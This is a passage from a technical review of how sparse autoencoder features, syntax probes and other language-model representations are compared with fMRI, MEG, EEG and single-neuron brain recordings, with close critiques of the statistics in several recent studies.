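The final regression always included the sentence's average surprisal, even if Lasso selected nothing else. Unexpected words take more effort to understand and are more common in some kinds of text. Without surprisal in the model, the regression could attribute a response to a feature for technical vocabulary when the response only reflects difficulty.

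The Matryoshka models used an average of about 18 features per voxel and predicted responses about as well as models built from the residual stream. They did better than models built from a JumpReLU SAE, an un-nested design that learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. Absorption is a plausible reason. If a voxel responds to women in general but the dictionary's general feature doesn't activate in some of those cases, the regression needs extra features to cover them.

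However, the residual-stream models also used Lasso, which puts dense dimensions at a disadvantage. Ridge regression on all 2,304 dimensions would be a harder test of whether the sparse description loses any information.

### Difficulty and abstractness

Tuckute and colleagues had found two patterns of response that recurred across people. One tracked how hard a sentence was to process, and the other tracked how abstract its meaning was. Together they accounted for about 32 percent of the explainable variance. Lepori and colleagues used these patterns to pick four groups of voxels, which responded more strongly to hard, easy, abstract or concrete sentences. Each group had 20 voxels per person.

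The SAE models reproduced the earlier interpretations and made them more specific. Among the 160 voxels that responded more strongly to abstract sentences, a feature for emotions raised the predicted response in 144, and a feature for scenery lowered it in 156.

This consistency is partly due to how the team chose the voxels. They picked voxels whose responses to the same 200 sentences followed the abstractness pattern, and a regression will select similar features for voxels with similar responses. The result shows that the method can sensibly label a known pattern, which is a useful check before applying it to an unknown one.

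Abstract and concrete voxels also appeared not to be simple opposites. In the models, a feature for people and events lowered the response of abstract voxels but did not reliably predict the response of concrete ones. Lasso is unstable, so the lack of a reliable effect in concrete voxels is hard to interpret. Adding the feature to every concrete voxel's model and checking its weight would be more informative.

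### Voxels that respond to people

Some voxels responded reliably to the sentences but followed neither pattern. Lepori and colleagues call them "Ghost" voxels and picked 20 per person, 160 in total. On average the models predicted these voxels poorly, with a normalised score of about 0.1. But Lepori and colleagues found a cluster of 32 among them that the same features could predict. Ten features characterised the cluster, including ones for relationships and emotions, people performing actions, and pronouns.

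The team then fitted those ten features to 1,490 other Ghost voxels across the left hemisphere and predicted 275 of them well. They counted a voxel as matching the original cluster if at least seven of its ten weights had the same sign as in that cluster. In the five participants with more than three matching voxels, 143 of 178 lay in the left temporoparietal junction, a region that researchers associate with thinking about other people's beliefs. Of the well-predicted voxels that did not match, only 20 of 86 lay there.

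At least 65 percent of the 275 voxels matched. If each sign were an independent coin toss, 17 percent would match by chance, but the ten features overlap in meaning, and if their signs always went together, 50 percent would. The number of matches is therefore unremarkable on its own. The voxels' location is stronger evidence, because the team used no anatomical information to choose them within the hemisphere.

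Neighbouring voxels have similar signals, so the 143 voxels provide far fewer than 143 independent observations. Three of the eight participants did not clearly show the effect. The team also did not run a separate test to locate each person's belief-reasoning areas, so they do not claim that these voxels belong to those areas.

The rest of the Ghost voxels may respond to something the language model does not represent, or 200 sentences may be too few to find the right features. *Crosscoders Identify Shared or Specific Features* describes a way to look for features that only the brain has. The method uses one sparse dictionary for both brain responses and model activations, and labels each feature as shared, specific to the brain or specific to the model.

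### Frontal and temporal regions

Lepori and colleagues next studied five language regions, three frontal and two temporal. They located these in each person by comparing brain responses to sentences and strings of nonwords in a separate scan. Adding language-model features to surprisal clearly improved predictions in the temporal regions. Predictions improved less in the frontal regions, with no significant improvement in the middle frontal gyrus.

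A non-significant gain in eight people doesn't show that a region is insensitive to content. But the difference between regions appeared again in two sets of 3-tesla recordings, one of five people reading 1,000 sentences and the other of people listening to nine stories of about five minutes each. The middle frontal gyrus had the smallest gain in all three datasets and the anterior temporal region the largest. If the regions did not differ, the same two regions would have the smallest and largest gains in both new datasets about once in 400 times. Consistent differences in signal quality could produce the same order, though, and only some of the analyses correct for them.

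*Back to the Feature* reported that Lasso selected different features for a frontal and a temporal region in ECoG recordings. Because lists of selected features are unstable, Lepori and colleagues instead tested how well the features that predicted one voxel could predict another. They refitted the weights for the second voxel but kept each weight's sign. The average score was 0.51 within a region and 0.50 between regions, so the regions appear to share most of their features. The same features rarely transferred between Ghost voxels, which shows that the test does not succeed automatically.

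The scores are probably too high. The team chose each voxel's features using all 200 sentences, including those they later used to test the second voxel. With about 11,000 active features to choose from, some will fit the first voxel's responses to these sentences by chance, and they will also fit any other voxel with similar responses. The chosen features also fit noise shared by voxels in the same scan, which may be part of why transfer was better within a person (0.61) than between people (0.49). Choosing features on half the sentences and testing transfer on the other half would avoid both problems.

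Across the language regions, the models used 828 features at least once, but a few were far more common than the rest. The scenery feature was the most common, and others responded to emotions, questions or specialised vocabulary.

Two common features were active when a sentence had few tokens. Every sentence had the same number of words, so these features in effect detected the absence of rare words, which the tokenizer splits into pieces. Listeners never encounter those pieces, but rare words are also harder for people, so the features can predict brain responses. They did so even when surprisal was included as a predictor.

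### General features predict better than specific ones

Lepori and colleagues used the nested dictionary to test whether the match with the brain comes from the model's general features or its more idiosyncratic ones. The first 128 features, which are the general ones, make up 0.4 percent of the dictionary, but Lasso selected them far more often than expected from their number. Models restricted to these 128 features also predicted responses better than models that could use any of the other 32,640. The same preference for general features appeared in the four groups of voxels and in the story recordings.

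"General" here refers to the first group of features, which, according to Chanin and colleagues, should contain the model's most frequent features, such as parts of speech. With only 128 features for a space of 2,304 dimensions, that group may also blend features that tend to occur together. It can resemble a summary of the model's main variation more than a list of simple concepts, so a comparison with the first 128 principal components would help show what the SAE adds.

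Frequency also affects what a regression can detect. If a feature is active in a fraction $p$ of the sentences and changes a voxel's response by $d$ standard deviations, its correlation with the response is

$$r = d\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

With $d = 0.6$, a feature active in 100 of the 200 sentences has a correlation of 0.30. A feature active in two has a correlation of 0.06, less than the typical error of about 0.07 in a correlation based on 200 sentences. Lasso would usually find the first and miss the second, although a voxel responds equally strongly to both.

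Lepori and colleagues checked how often the features in each part of the dictionary were active.

| Position in the dictionary | Features | Active in at least 1 sentence | Active in at least 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–128 | 128 | 122 | 45 |
| 129–512 | 384 | 342 | 48 |
| 513–2,048 | 1,536 | 1,186 | 41 |
| 2,049–8,192 | 6,144 | 3,397 | 51 |
| 8,193–32,768 | 24,576 | 5,921 | 37 |

The later groups together contain 177 features that were active in at least 50 sentences, about four times as many as the first group, so a shortage of active features can't explain the result. But the later groups also contain more than 10,000 rarer features, which add noise to the selection. A fairer comparison would use only features of similar frequency.

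A voxel is also large enough to mix neurons for dogs, horses and cats, and its signal will then follow "animal" even though no single neuron does. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a coarse signal need not match the general features of a language model. This is fair, because the brain's broad categories could have differed from the model's. The match is therefore evidence about which broad distinctions the two systems share, but it cannot show that the brain lacks finer ones.

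### Sorting features by type

Guo and colleagues wanted to know why a language model's middle layers predict the brain best. They trained SAEs on every fourth layer of GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B, with about 16,000 and 33,000 features per layer respectively. They then used GPT-4 to label each feature as semantic, syntactic, lexical (about word form), predictive or other, based on the 20 tokens that most activated it. Predictive features are those whose activity tracks the model's uncertainty about the next word.

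In layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, where predictions were best, predictions from all the features together had an average correlation of 0.304 with held-out fMRI responses. Predictions from the semantic features alone, which make up 41 percent of the total, had an average correlation of 0.285. The claim that semantic features recover 94 percent of peak performance comes from the ratio of these correlations. Measured by variance explained, they recover 88 percent.

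The non-semantic features alone reached 0.189, or 62 percent of the peak by the same measure. The semantic and non-semantic percentages add up to more than 100 because the two sets of features carry overlapping information. Removing the semantic features eliminated 52 percent of the explained variance, which is a better measure of what only they contribute.

A random set of features, equal in number to the semantic features, reached 0.198. Another random set, matched to them on total activation variance, reached 0.213, so the semantic features' advantage is not just due to their being more active. This second set must have included some semantic features, because it needed 52 percent of the variance and the other features carry only 48 percent. It contained about 55 percent of all features, so it would normally include more than half of the semantic ones. Since the semantic features overlap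 heavily, it is surprising that so many of them helped so little.

Speech rate may explain part of what the random sets predict. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues found that word rate and position predicted brain responses about as well as trained language models did in the datasets they examined. Guo and colleagues avoided one common error by testing on whole held-out stories. But if they summed each feature's activity over a scan, as one description of their method suggests, faster speech would raise the values of most features. The analysis should then include word rate as a separate predictor. Lepori and colleagues' main data don't have this problem because every sentence has the same duration and number of words.

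Two graduate students checked 500 of GPT-4's labels. The paper reports that they disagreed with 14 percent overall and with 11 percent of the semantic labels, but its detailed breakdown implies 21 and 18 percent. Some labels also look doubtful. One feature labeled "semantic" was active on "old", "ancient", "ran", "dark" and "cold", which have no obvious meaning in common. Errors of this size probably don't change the overall ranking, because semantic features still came first when the team randomly changed a fifth of the labels.

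Guo and colleagues suggest that middle layers predict the brain best because they have the most semantic features. Their figures only partly support this. Layers 12 and 36 both have 27 percent semantic features and similar scores (0.258 and 0.261), as their explanation would lead us to expect. But layers 4 and 44 also have similar scores (0.195 and 0.198), although one has 12 percent semantic features and the other has 22 percent.

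### Comparing features with a map from earlier studies

The most original part of the study tests where in the brain different meanings are represented. The study divided the semantic features into five kinds: concreteness, events, emotion, social and mental content, and space. It used three earlier brain studies to predict which of five regions each kind would match best, marking 10 of the 25 possible combinations as predicted.

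The correlation between the predicted grid and the observed scores was 0.72. The highest possible value is about 0.85, because the predictions are only yes or no while the scores can all differ. A correlation of 0.72 means a randomly chosen predicted combination scored higher than a randomly chosen unpredicted one about 92 percent of the time.

Most of the match must come from something other than how easy each region is to predict overall. Those differences could produce a match without any link between particular meanings and particular places, because the team had marked more combinations in the posterior temporal region, which is the easiest of the five to predict whatever the feature. But if every score depended only on its region's overall predictability, the correlation would be only about 0.23.

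A more serious doubt concerns the predicted map, which Guo and colleagues built themselves. They say they built it before looking at the SAE results and required at least two of the three earlier studies to support each prediction. But they list only one study for the link between events and the inferior frontal region. They list two for the link between space and the posterior temporal region, but the finding they cite from one of them is about other regions. The earlier studies are also not fully independent. Alexander Huth and Jack Gallant co-wrote two of them, and Huth's group produced the fMRI dataset on which the team tested the map.

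The paper also reports its individual results inconsistently. It says that seven combinations were statistically significant, six of them predicted, but then describes eight as significant, all of them predicted.

To check whether an SAE was necessary, the team repeated the test with ratings of single words for concreteness, emotional tone and social content. The correlation with the map was only 0.31. This comparison favours the SAE, because it had thousands of features that depend on context, while the four ratings ignore context. A fairer comparison would use a set of about 100 yes-or-no questions about the text, answered by a language model, which predicted brain activity about as well as the semantic features did (0.278 compared with 0.285). Researchers could sort these questions into the same five kinds and test them against the same map.

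### Ablation and reading times

Guo and colleagues also replaced the activity of the semantic features with its average and measured how much accuracy the encoding model lost. They report that the squared correlation fell by 0.14, which is impossible because it started at 0.092 and cannot be negative. They may have used another measure of explained variance, which can drop below zero when predictions are worse than guessing the average. When they refitted the regression without semantic information, the squared correlation fell by about 0.055. Both versions remove predictors from a regression and change nothing in the brain, so they add little to the earlier comparison of feature sets.

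The reading-time analysis used different volunteers, 181 people who read stories one word at a time. The team compressed the semantic features into 50 components. Adding them to a statistical model that already included word length, frequency and surprisal raised its log likelihood, a measure of fit, by 38.4.

Adding 50 unrelated predictors should raise the log-likelihood by about 25 by chance. The paper reports a rise of only 2.1 for random features, which suggests that the analysis did not work as described. If all 50 components entered the model, the gain of 38.4 has a p-value of about 0.009, rather than the reported value of below 0.001. In that case, the second dataset's gain of 24.7 for how long readers' eyes first rested on each word would be no better than chance.

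### Where the two studies can be compared

The accuracy scores of the two studies are not comparable, because Lepori and colleagues divide theirs by the noise ceiling and Guo and colleagues do not. Two of the five regions that Guo and colleagues studied, the angular gyrus and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, are also not among the five that Lepori and colleagues studied. Guo and colleagues located their regions with a standard anatomical map, although language areas vary in position from person to person.

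The findings on the contrast between frontal and temporal regions are compatible. In Guo and colleagues' data, semantic features alone recovered 96 percent of the full score in the posterior temporal region but 89 percent in the inferior frontal region, where syntactic features did relatively well. However, their encoding models had no separate term for surprisal. Since surprisal alone predicts frontal responses fairly well, some of the effect they attribute to meaning may be due to processing difficulty. Adding surprisal to their regression would show how much.

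Their data also indirectly support the importance of general features. Enlarging the GPT-2 XL dictionary from about 8,000 features to about 32,000 raised the score only from 0.298 to 0.305. If the brain's responses depended heavily on fine distinctions, the extra features should have helped more. However, fMRI may be too coarse to detect such distinctions.

Guo and colleagues found that spatial features predict the posterior temporal region's response well, and they interpret this as a sign that the region represents spatial meaning. However, a prediction score doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the response. Lepori and colleagues' models do show this. In those models, the scenery feature was the most common one in the language areas, and it typically lowered the response. Both results could be correct if these areas respond less when a sentence describes a scene.

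## Probes for grammar, from model activations to brain recordings

An SAE feature can mark a word as a noun, but grammar also depends on how words relate to one another. "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" use the same words but reverse who chases whom. Probes suit the study of these relations because researchers choose in advance which property to look for.

### Distances in a syntax tree

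Linguists often describe a sentence with a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on and has the main verb at its root. In "The cat chases the mouse", "cat" and "mouse" both depend on "chases", and each "the" depends on its noun. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "cat" and "mouse" are two apart.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning proposed that language models represent these distances in their word vectors. Their structural probe is a matrix $B$ that maps the vectors $h_i$ from one layer into a smaller space, where

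$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \approx d_{tree}(i,j).$$

Training adjusts only $B$, using sentences that people have already parsed, and leaves the language model unchanged.

Squared distances can match distances in a tree because they add up along any path, as long as every link has its own perpendicular direction. If the probe puts "chases" at (0, 0), "cat" at (1, 0) and "mouse" at (0, 1), the squared distance between the two nouns is 1 + 1 = 2, the number of links between them in the tree. To turn distances back into a tree, researchers connect the closest words first and skip any link that would close a loop.

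If "cat" and "mouse" trade places, all the distances stay the same, so the structural probe can't tell who is chasing whom. Diego-Simón, D'Ascoli and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, solved this by using direction as well as distance. Their polar probe adds a second term to the training loss. For two links with difference vectors $s$ and $s'$, the term is

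$$\big(\cos(Bs,\,Bs') - \mathbb{1}[\text{same type}]\big)^2,$$

where the indicator is 1 if the links are of the same type and 0 otherwise. Links of the same type therefore come to point the same way, and links of different types come to lie at right angles. In the example, a noun at (1, 0) from its verb is the subject and a noun at (0, 1) is the object.

On new sentences, two links of the same type were better aligned than two links of different types 95 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the models' raw activations and 74 percent for the structural probe. The structural probe is a weak baseline here because it was not trained to separate types. The raw activations are a more informative baseline. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that their score is high because nouns, verbs and other word classes form clusters. The difference between a noun's vector and the vector for "the"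 is then recognisable without any tree. Subjects and objects are harder to tell apart because both link a noun to a verb, but English word order usually distinguishes them.

A stricter score counts a link only if the probe gets both words, the type and the direction right. By this measure the polar probe recovered 70 percent of links from BERT-large, 63 percent from Llama 2 and 61 percent from Mistral-7B.

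### When the probe follows word order

Words that depend on each other are often neighbours, so a probe can score well just by linking adjacent words. This method finds both correct links in "The mouse moves", but it wrongly links "cat" to "moves" in "The mouse by the cat moves".

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested the structural and polar probes on natural text and on 80,000 sentences built to vary one property at a time. When a single phrase such as "by the cat" came before the verb, the probes produced more wrong parses than correct ones. Adverbs also caused errors. Accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points when the verb was three words from its subject. For links about ten levels deep in the syntax tree, the probes did no better than the raw activations.

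Word surprisal made little difference, which suggests that the probes do not simply recognise common word combinations. However, the paper cites earlier work in which probes generalised poorly to sentences made of nonsense words. Overall, the probes recovered trees much better than a baseline that used only the distance between words in the sentence.

The failures may occur because most links in the training text join neighbouring words, because a linear map is too limited, or because the language model represents long-range links poorly. A probe trained directly on brain recordings would face a further problem because neural activity from one word carries over to the next, which would make responses to neighbouring words similar even in a brain that did not process grammar.

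### Parse depth in BERT and in listeners

Lyu, Marslen-Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Finding structure during incremental speech comprehension*, avoided that problem by training the probe on BERT and comparing its output with brain activity. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG) and electroencephalography (EEG), which measure the magnetic and electrical fields of active neurons from outside the head. Both can time brain activity to the millisecond, but researchers have to estimate where in the brain the signals come from.

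The probe in this study estimates each word's depth, the number of links between the word and the root of the tree, as $\lVert Bh_i\rVert^2$. Sixteen people listened to sentences such as "The dog found in the park was covered in mud". After "The dog found", most listeners expect to hear what it found. In this active reading, "found" is the main verb and has a depth of 0. In the passive reading, someone found the dog, and "found" has a depth of 2. Half of the 120 sentences analysed had a verb like "walked", which needs no object, so the active reading stays plausible until "was".

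The team gave BERT each sentence one word at a time, so it had only the words the listener had already heard. As BERT received "in the park", the estimated depth of "found" rose towards 2. The estimates also correlated with how other volunteers completed the unfinished sentences. The team then used representational similarity analysis to compare the estimated depths with brain activity in small regions and 60-millisecond windows.

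| Word being heard | Where the depths of all words so far matched brain activity | Reading that matched |
|---|---|---|
| First verb ("found") | Frontal and temporal regions on both sides | Active |
| Preposition ("in") | Left frontal and temporal regions | Passive |
| Main verb ("was") | Left frontal, temporal and inferior parietal regions | Passive, but only at p = 0.06 |

The most sustained matches were in the left inferior frontal gyrus and the left anterior temporal lobe. Once listeners could recognise the main verb, the *change* in the first verb's depth matched activity in the left posterior temporal and inferior parietal regions, and then further forward in the temporal lobe. This pattern plausibly reflects listeners revising their interpretation.

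This may not be a trace of grammar alone, because the "parse depths" mix structure with meaning. All 120 sentences have the same structure up to the main verb, so an ordinary parse would give corresponding words the same depths. The differences between sentences that the analysis relied on must therefore come from the particular words. Lyu and colleagues intended this, because they think listeners combine grammar with knowledge of what dogs and kings are likely to do.

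The timing of the matches shows that the depths reflect the particular words as well as sentence structure. The first match began at the onset of the first verb, before anyone could have recognised that word, and Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the different subject nouns. Even the depth of the opening "The" differed between the two kinds of sentence, although its place in the tree was the same. Comparing the depths with ordinary word vectors for the nouns would help show how much the structural information adds.

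The journal *eLife* called the study valuable and its evidence convincing. One reviewer remained unsure that the language model added much. In reply to another reviewer, the team tested simpler measures, such as how often a verb takes an object, and found no significant match. This alone doesn't show that BERT's measures are better, because the difference between a significant and a non-significant result may not be significant. In a stronger check, the team removed the effect of how volunteers completed the sentences, and BERT's matches at the preposition and main verb hardly changed.

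### Sentences with a fixed rhythm

Researchers can apply frequency tagging to models and brains in the same way. Volunteers hear one-syllable words at a steady four per second. Every two words form a phrase and every four form a sentence, so phrases occur at 2 Hz (twice per second) and sentences at 1 Hz. A rhythm of 1 or 2 Hz in brain activity suggests that the listener has grouped the words.

An, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, applied this to individual MLP neurons in six language models by treating each word, or each syllable in Chinese, as a quarter of a second. If a neuron's average responses to the four words are $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the strengths of the two rhythms are

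$$F_{1\,Hz} = \sqrt{(a-c)^2 + (b-d)^2}, \qquad F_{2\,Hz} = |a-b+c-d|.$$

Here are some hypothetical neurons responding to sentences such as "old dogs chase cats".

| The neuron responds to | Responses | 1 Hz | 2 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole first phrase | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| The first word of each phrase | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The first word of the sentence | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Any noun | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 2 |

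The noun neuron has as strong a phrase rhythm as the neuron that detects phrases. An and colleagues know about this problem and added a control that shuffles the words within each sentence. But shuffling removes the regular positions of the nouns along with the phrases, so both neurons lose their rhythm and still appear to track grammar. A better control would keep the phrase boundaries but vary the parts of speech, for example by mixing "old dogs chase cats" with "they both sing well".

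For the brain data, 26 Chinese speakers listened to four-syllable sentences while electrodes inside their brains recorded the activity of nearby neurons. Phrase rhythms were most common in the auditory cortex and sentence rhythms in higher regions such as the inferior frontal gyrus. In the models, layers with many sentence neurons also had many phrase neurons, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.99. Across the 12 brain regions, the correlation was about −0.2 in each hemisphere. An and colleagues conclude that brains separate the two levels while models combine them. With only 12 regions, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.4, so the two levels may not be independent in the brain, though they do seem less closely linked than in the models. Part of the link in models may also be an artefact, since a neuron that responds only to the first word of a sentence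 has both rhythms.

The team then compared models and brains with representational similarity analysis, and averaged the 100 highest correlations between a neuron and an electrode.

| Model | Left hemisphere | Right hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.654 | 0.442 |
| Gemma | 0.582 | 0.411 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.644 | 0.450 |
| Llama 2 | 0.645 | 0.439 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.514 | 0.405 |
| GLM-4 | 0.630 | 0.445 |

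Gemma 2 was more similar to the brain than its predecessor, while Llama 3.1 was less similar than Llama 2. The same happened with a second set of recordings, in which people heard separate phrases. An and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.1's training on more code, languages and synthetic text made it less brain-like, but they did not test this. GPT-2, the oldest model, had the highest score, so better language ability doesn't guarantee a better match.

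These scores also depend on how many neurons and electrodes are compared. Even with pure noise, the 100 best pairs out of a million will have higher correlations than the 100 best out of a thousand. The largest share of grammatical neurons in any layer fell from 11 percent in Llama 2 to 4.5 percent in Llama 3.1, which could lower the score by itself. But this share also fell slightly from Gemma to Gemma 2, and the score rose. Comparing equal numbers of neurons and electrodes would show how much these numbers affect the scores, including the difference between hemispheres.

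### Single neurons during conversation

In *Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models*, Cai, Kfir and colleagues (2026) recorded single neurons across the frontal and temporal cortex. According to NIH, eight patients with epilepsy had natural conversations on a wide range of topics during the recordings, and the team aligned the transcripts with the activity of hundreds of neurons. Language models helped because they can represent the grammar and meaning of free speech as numbers. BrainPost's *Using Large Language Models to Map Grammar in the Brain* points out that researchers therefore don't need to design awkward sentences for patients to say.

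Some neurons reflected a word's part of speech or its grammatical relationship to other words, while others followed larger structures, such as the transition from one phrase to the next. Together they carried information about both grammar and meaning, and their activity also depended on the sentence. They seem more specialised than the polysemantic neurons reported in the hippocampus. Neurons encoded linguistic information mainly in the left hemisphere. Cai and colleagues also found that single neurons represented language differently from the wider electrical field around them. A population signal without a grammatical pattern is therefore weak evidence that the underlying neurons don't encode grammar.

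The signals appeared up to a second before a word, according to the hospital's summary, *Researchers Find Individual Neurons That Capture the Building Blocks of Human Speech*. Speakers presumably plan ahead, but at an ordinary pace they also say two or three other words in that second. The signals may partly reflect those earlier words, as may apparent prediction in listeners.

The summary also states that human neurons and large AI models process language in similar ways, but a correlation with a language model's description of the speech is not enough to show that.

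### Who did what to whom

Stories and conversations rarely separate grammar from word meaning, because sentences with different structures usually contain different words. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, designed 108 sentences to separate them. They took sentences such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and swapped the people and things around, changing who did what to whom, or added and replaced phrases. Thirty people read the sentences in a 7-tesla scanner. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, describe working out these roles as a kind of understanding "tightly linked to language", unlike many of the reasoning abilities that critics say models lack.

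Fodor and colleagues compared brain activity with several ways of representing a sentence. One averaged the static vectors of the sentence's words. Others used a single vector from a transformer, a graph of the sentence's meaning, or a hybrid with a separate vector for each role, such as who acts and who receives. The key comparisons were 918 pairs of sentences that shared most of their words. The table shows how well the similarities between sentences in each representation correlated with those in the brain's language network and with similarity ratings from 502 other people.

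| Representation | Correlation with brain | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (mean of five) | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Meaning graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate vector for each role | 0.070 | 0.698 |

A negative correlation means that sentence pairs that are more similar in the model tend to be less similar in the brain. For example, averaging word vectors makes "The nurse thanked the pilot" identical to "The pilot thanked the nurse" but slightly different from "The nurse thanked the pilot yesterday". If the brain treats the swap as a bigger change than the added word, its order of similarity is the reverse of the model's. Transformers also represented swapped sentences as too similar, but less so than word averages did.

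Over all 5,778 pairs, most of which had different words, transformers and word averages matched the language network about equally well. An ordinary set of stimuli could therefore hide the difference.

The positive correlations are small, and human ratings of meaning had almost no correlation with brain activity on these pairs. Fodor and colleagues suggest that comparing many similar sentences side by side is a different task from reading them one at a time. They may be right, but it is still somewhat unclear what the brain similarities measure.

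The text's visual appearance may also have affected the results. The meaning graph matched the visual cortex best, but a region that processes how text looks should not represent roles. When the team removed the similarities found in the visual cortex, the ranking of the models stayed the same, but a reviewer noted in the reports published with *When word order matters* that the correlations for the structural models shrank. The reviewer also noted that the choice of similarity measure could change the sign of a model's correlation. The journal rated the evidence as solid.

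Fodor and colleagues stress that their results "do not show that transformers fail" to represent roles. Their most successful representation used GPT-4 to identify the roles. When they asked GPT-4 directly how similar the sentences were, its answers correlated with human ratings at 0.838, higher than any representation in the table. The gap is between the overall sentence similarities in the brain and those in the transformers' sentence vectors. Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, doubt that explicit structures are the right alternative, arguing that rule-based systems could not handle how much natural language depends on context.

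### Readable information and used information

A probe can recover roles from a model's activations even when the model's sentence similarities don't match the brain's. Suppose words account for 98 percent of the squared length of a sentence vector and roles for 2 percent, and that swapping the roles reverses the role part. The cosine similarity of the two sentences is then 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, but a linear probe can still read the roles perfectly by using only the role part. If roles made up 30 percent of the brain's response, the same swap would give a similarity of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The probe shows that the information is present, and the similarity shows how much of the overall response it accounts for, but neither shows whether later processing uses it.

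Mistakes give a better clue to whether a language model uses the tree that a probe recovers. If it does, the model and the probe should tend to go wrong on the same sentences. The 2025 study of the polar probe suggests that they don't. The probe did worse when the nearby noun agreed with the subject in number, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", than when it did not, as in "The mouse by the cats moves". But earlier studies found that a matching noun makes language models more confident of the right verb form. This makes sense if the models need only the number of the nouns, since both nouns in the first sentence are singular and take "moves". A model can therefore choose the correct verb without using the link between subject and verb that the probe is meant to detect. To test directly whether the model uses that link, researchers would have to change the relevant part of its activations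 and see whether the verb changes.

Researchers could look for the same connection in listeners, between what is decoded from their brains and what they do. Lyu and colleagues compared BERT's parse depths with sentence completions from volunteers who were not in the scanner. A stronger test would stop the audio after "The dog found in the park" and ask the listener in the scanner to complete the sentence. If brain activity just before the answer predicted which reading that listener had chosen, even among repetitions of the same sentence, the words alone could not explain the result.

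## Sparse autoencoders trained on neural recordings

A grammar probe can find only the property it is trained to detect. An SAE is trained without a target property, so it could in principle find features of neural activity that nobody has thought of. The fMRI and ECoG studies used SAEs trained on language models, but a few groups have trained SAEs on neural recordings, or on a transformer that takes recordings as input. Most of their data come from mice responding to rewards, smells and moving stripes rather than words.

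### From activations to recordings

Electrodes miss most of the neurons in a brain area, which can make features impossible to separate. Suppose a brain represented three features with two neurons, as in the triangle example, and an electrode recorded only the first neuron. Features 2 and 3 both change that neuron's activity by −0.5, so no method could tell them apart from this recording. With recordings of both neurons, an SAE can recover all three features as long as they are rarely active together. *Complete or Sparse* (2026), a theoretical paper, proves that when a network has too few neurons for its features, the best code spreads the features across the neurons in a way that supports compressed sensing. Compressed sensing recovers a sparse signal from fewer measurements than unknowns, but a neural recording may lack some of the measurements it requires.

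Spikes are also much noisier than activations. A language model normally gives the same activations every time it processes the same text. But if a neuron averages two spikes per time window and its counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual simple model of random counts, it will fire no spikes in about 14 percent of windows and four or more about equally often. An SAE trained with squared error may use some of its features to reconstruct this randomness. Squared error also penalises every miss of three spikes equally, although such a miss is routine for a neuron that averages 50 spikes and very rare for one that averages 0.5.

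Features are also harder to label. Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Black Boxes* that neural recordings have no predefined vocabulary or tokens. A researcher who looks up the moments when a feature was most active has to interpret it from neural activity and the experiment's records of the animal and its surroundings, rather than from text.

The recorded neurons also change between sessions. An SAE's direction for a feature has one number per neuron, so it doesn't apply to a different set of neurons. One solution is to give each session its own input layer, which maps its neurons into a shared space. The Francis Crick Institute's *SPARKS*, an attention-based model for neural recordings, works this way. Once trained, it reached its final accuracy on a new session within about 50 passes through the data. An SAE trained on such a space could use one dictionary for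 every session, but its features would be directions in a model instead of patterns across recorded neurons.

### NLDisco

*NLDisco* (Pouget, Bhagat and Molas-Medina) presents a pipeline for discovering interpretable latents in neural recordings, based on the success of sparse dictionaries in AI interpretability. Users train a sparse encoder-decoder network on their recordings. According to the tutorial, the aim is to find hidden units that correspond to specific variables in the animal's behaviour or environment.

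The team's pipeline recovered the known features in synthetic data, but the paper's abstract reports no results on real recordings. The value of the synthetic test depends on how realistic the data were. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with correlated and hierarchical artificial features, one SAE design improved its reconstructions without learning the true features.

Matching hidden units to variables in real recordings can also produce false matches. Comparing 200 units with 20 variables makes 4,000 comparisons, and about 200 of them would pass a 5 percent significance threshold by chance. Slow changes in both firing and behaviour would produce still more false matches, a problem that also affected the hippocampal studies of context. Researchers can check the matches on a continuous stretch of data held out from the same session. Checking them in another animal is harder because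 the dictionary doesn't fit the new neurons.

### DUNL: sparse events in time

Tolooshams, Matias and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals*, start from an explicit model of how events produce neural activity. Their method, deconvolutional unrolled neural learning (DUNL), appeared in the journal *Neuron*. It describes a neuron's expected activity at time $t$ as

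$$\mu(t) = g\Big(a + \sum_k \sum_s h_k(s)\, x_k(t-s)\Big).$$

Here $a$ is the baseline, and the kernel $h_k$ is the time course of the response to one kind of event. The code $x_k$ is zero except when such an event occurs, and its value then gives the strength of the response. The function $g$ converts the sum into a valid average for the type of recording.

Suppose a kernel has the values 5, 3 and 1, the baseline is zero and $g$ leaves its input unchanged. An event of strength 2 adds 10, 6 and 2 to the activity. If an event of strength 1 follows one step later, it adds 5, 3 and 1, and the recorded activity is 10, 11, 5 and 1. DUNL has to recover the kernels and the events from such sums.

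This design avoids several difficulties with brain data. DUNL's dictionary consists of kernels, which are shapes in time, so DUNL works on a single neuron, and researchers can compare kernels from different sessions without matching the neurons. When the data are spikes, DUNL replaces squared error with a Poisson or binomial likelihood. According to the Kempner Institute's *Study Introduces Innovative Method to Decode Complex Neural Data*, it also performs well without large datasets.

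DUNL finds the codes by an iterative procedure. For data with Gaussian noise and responses that are never negative, each step has the form

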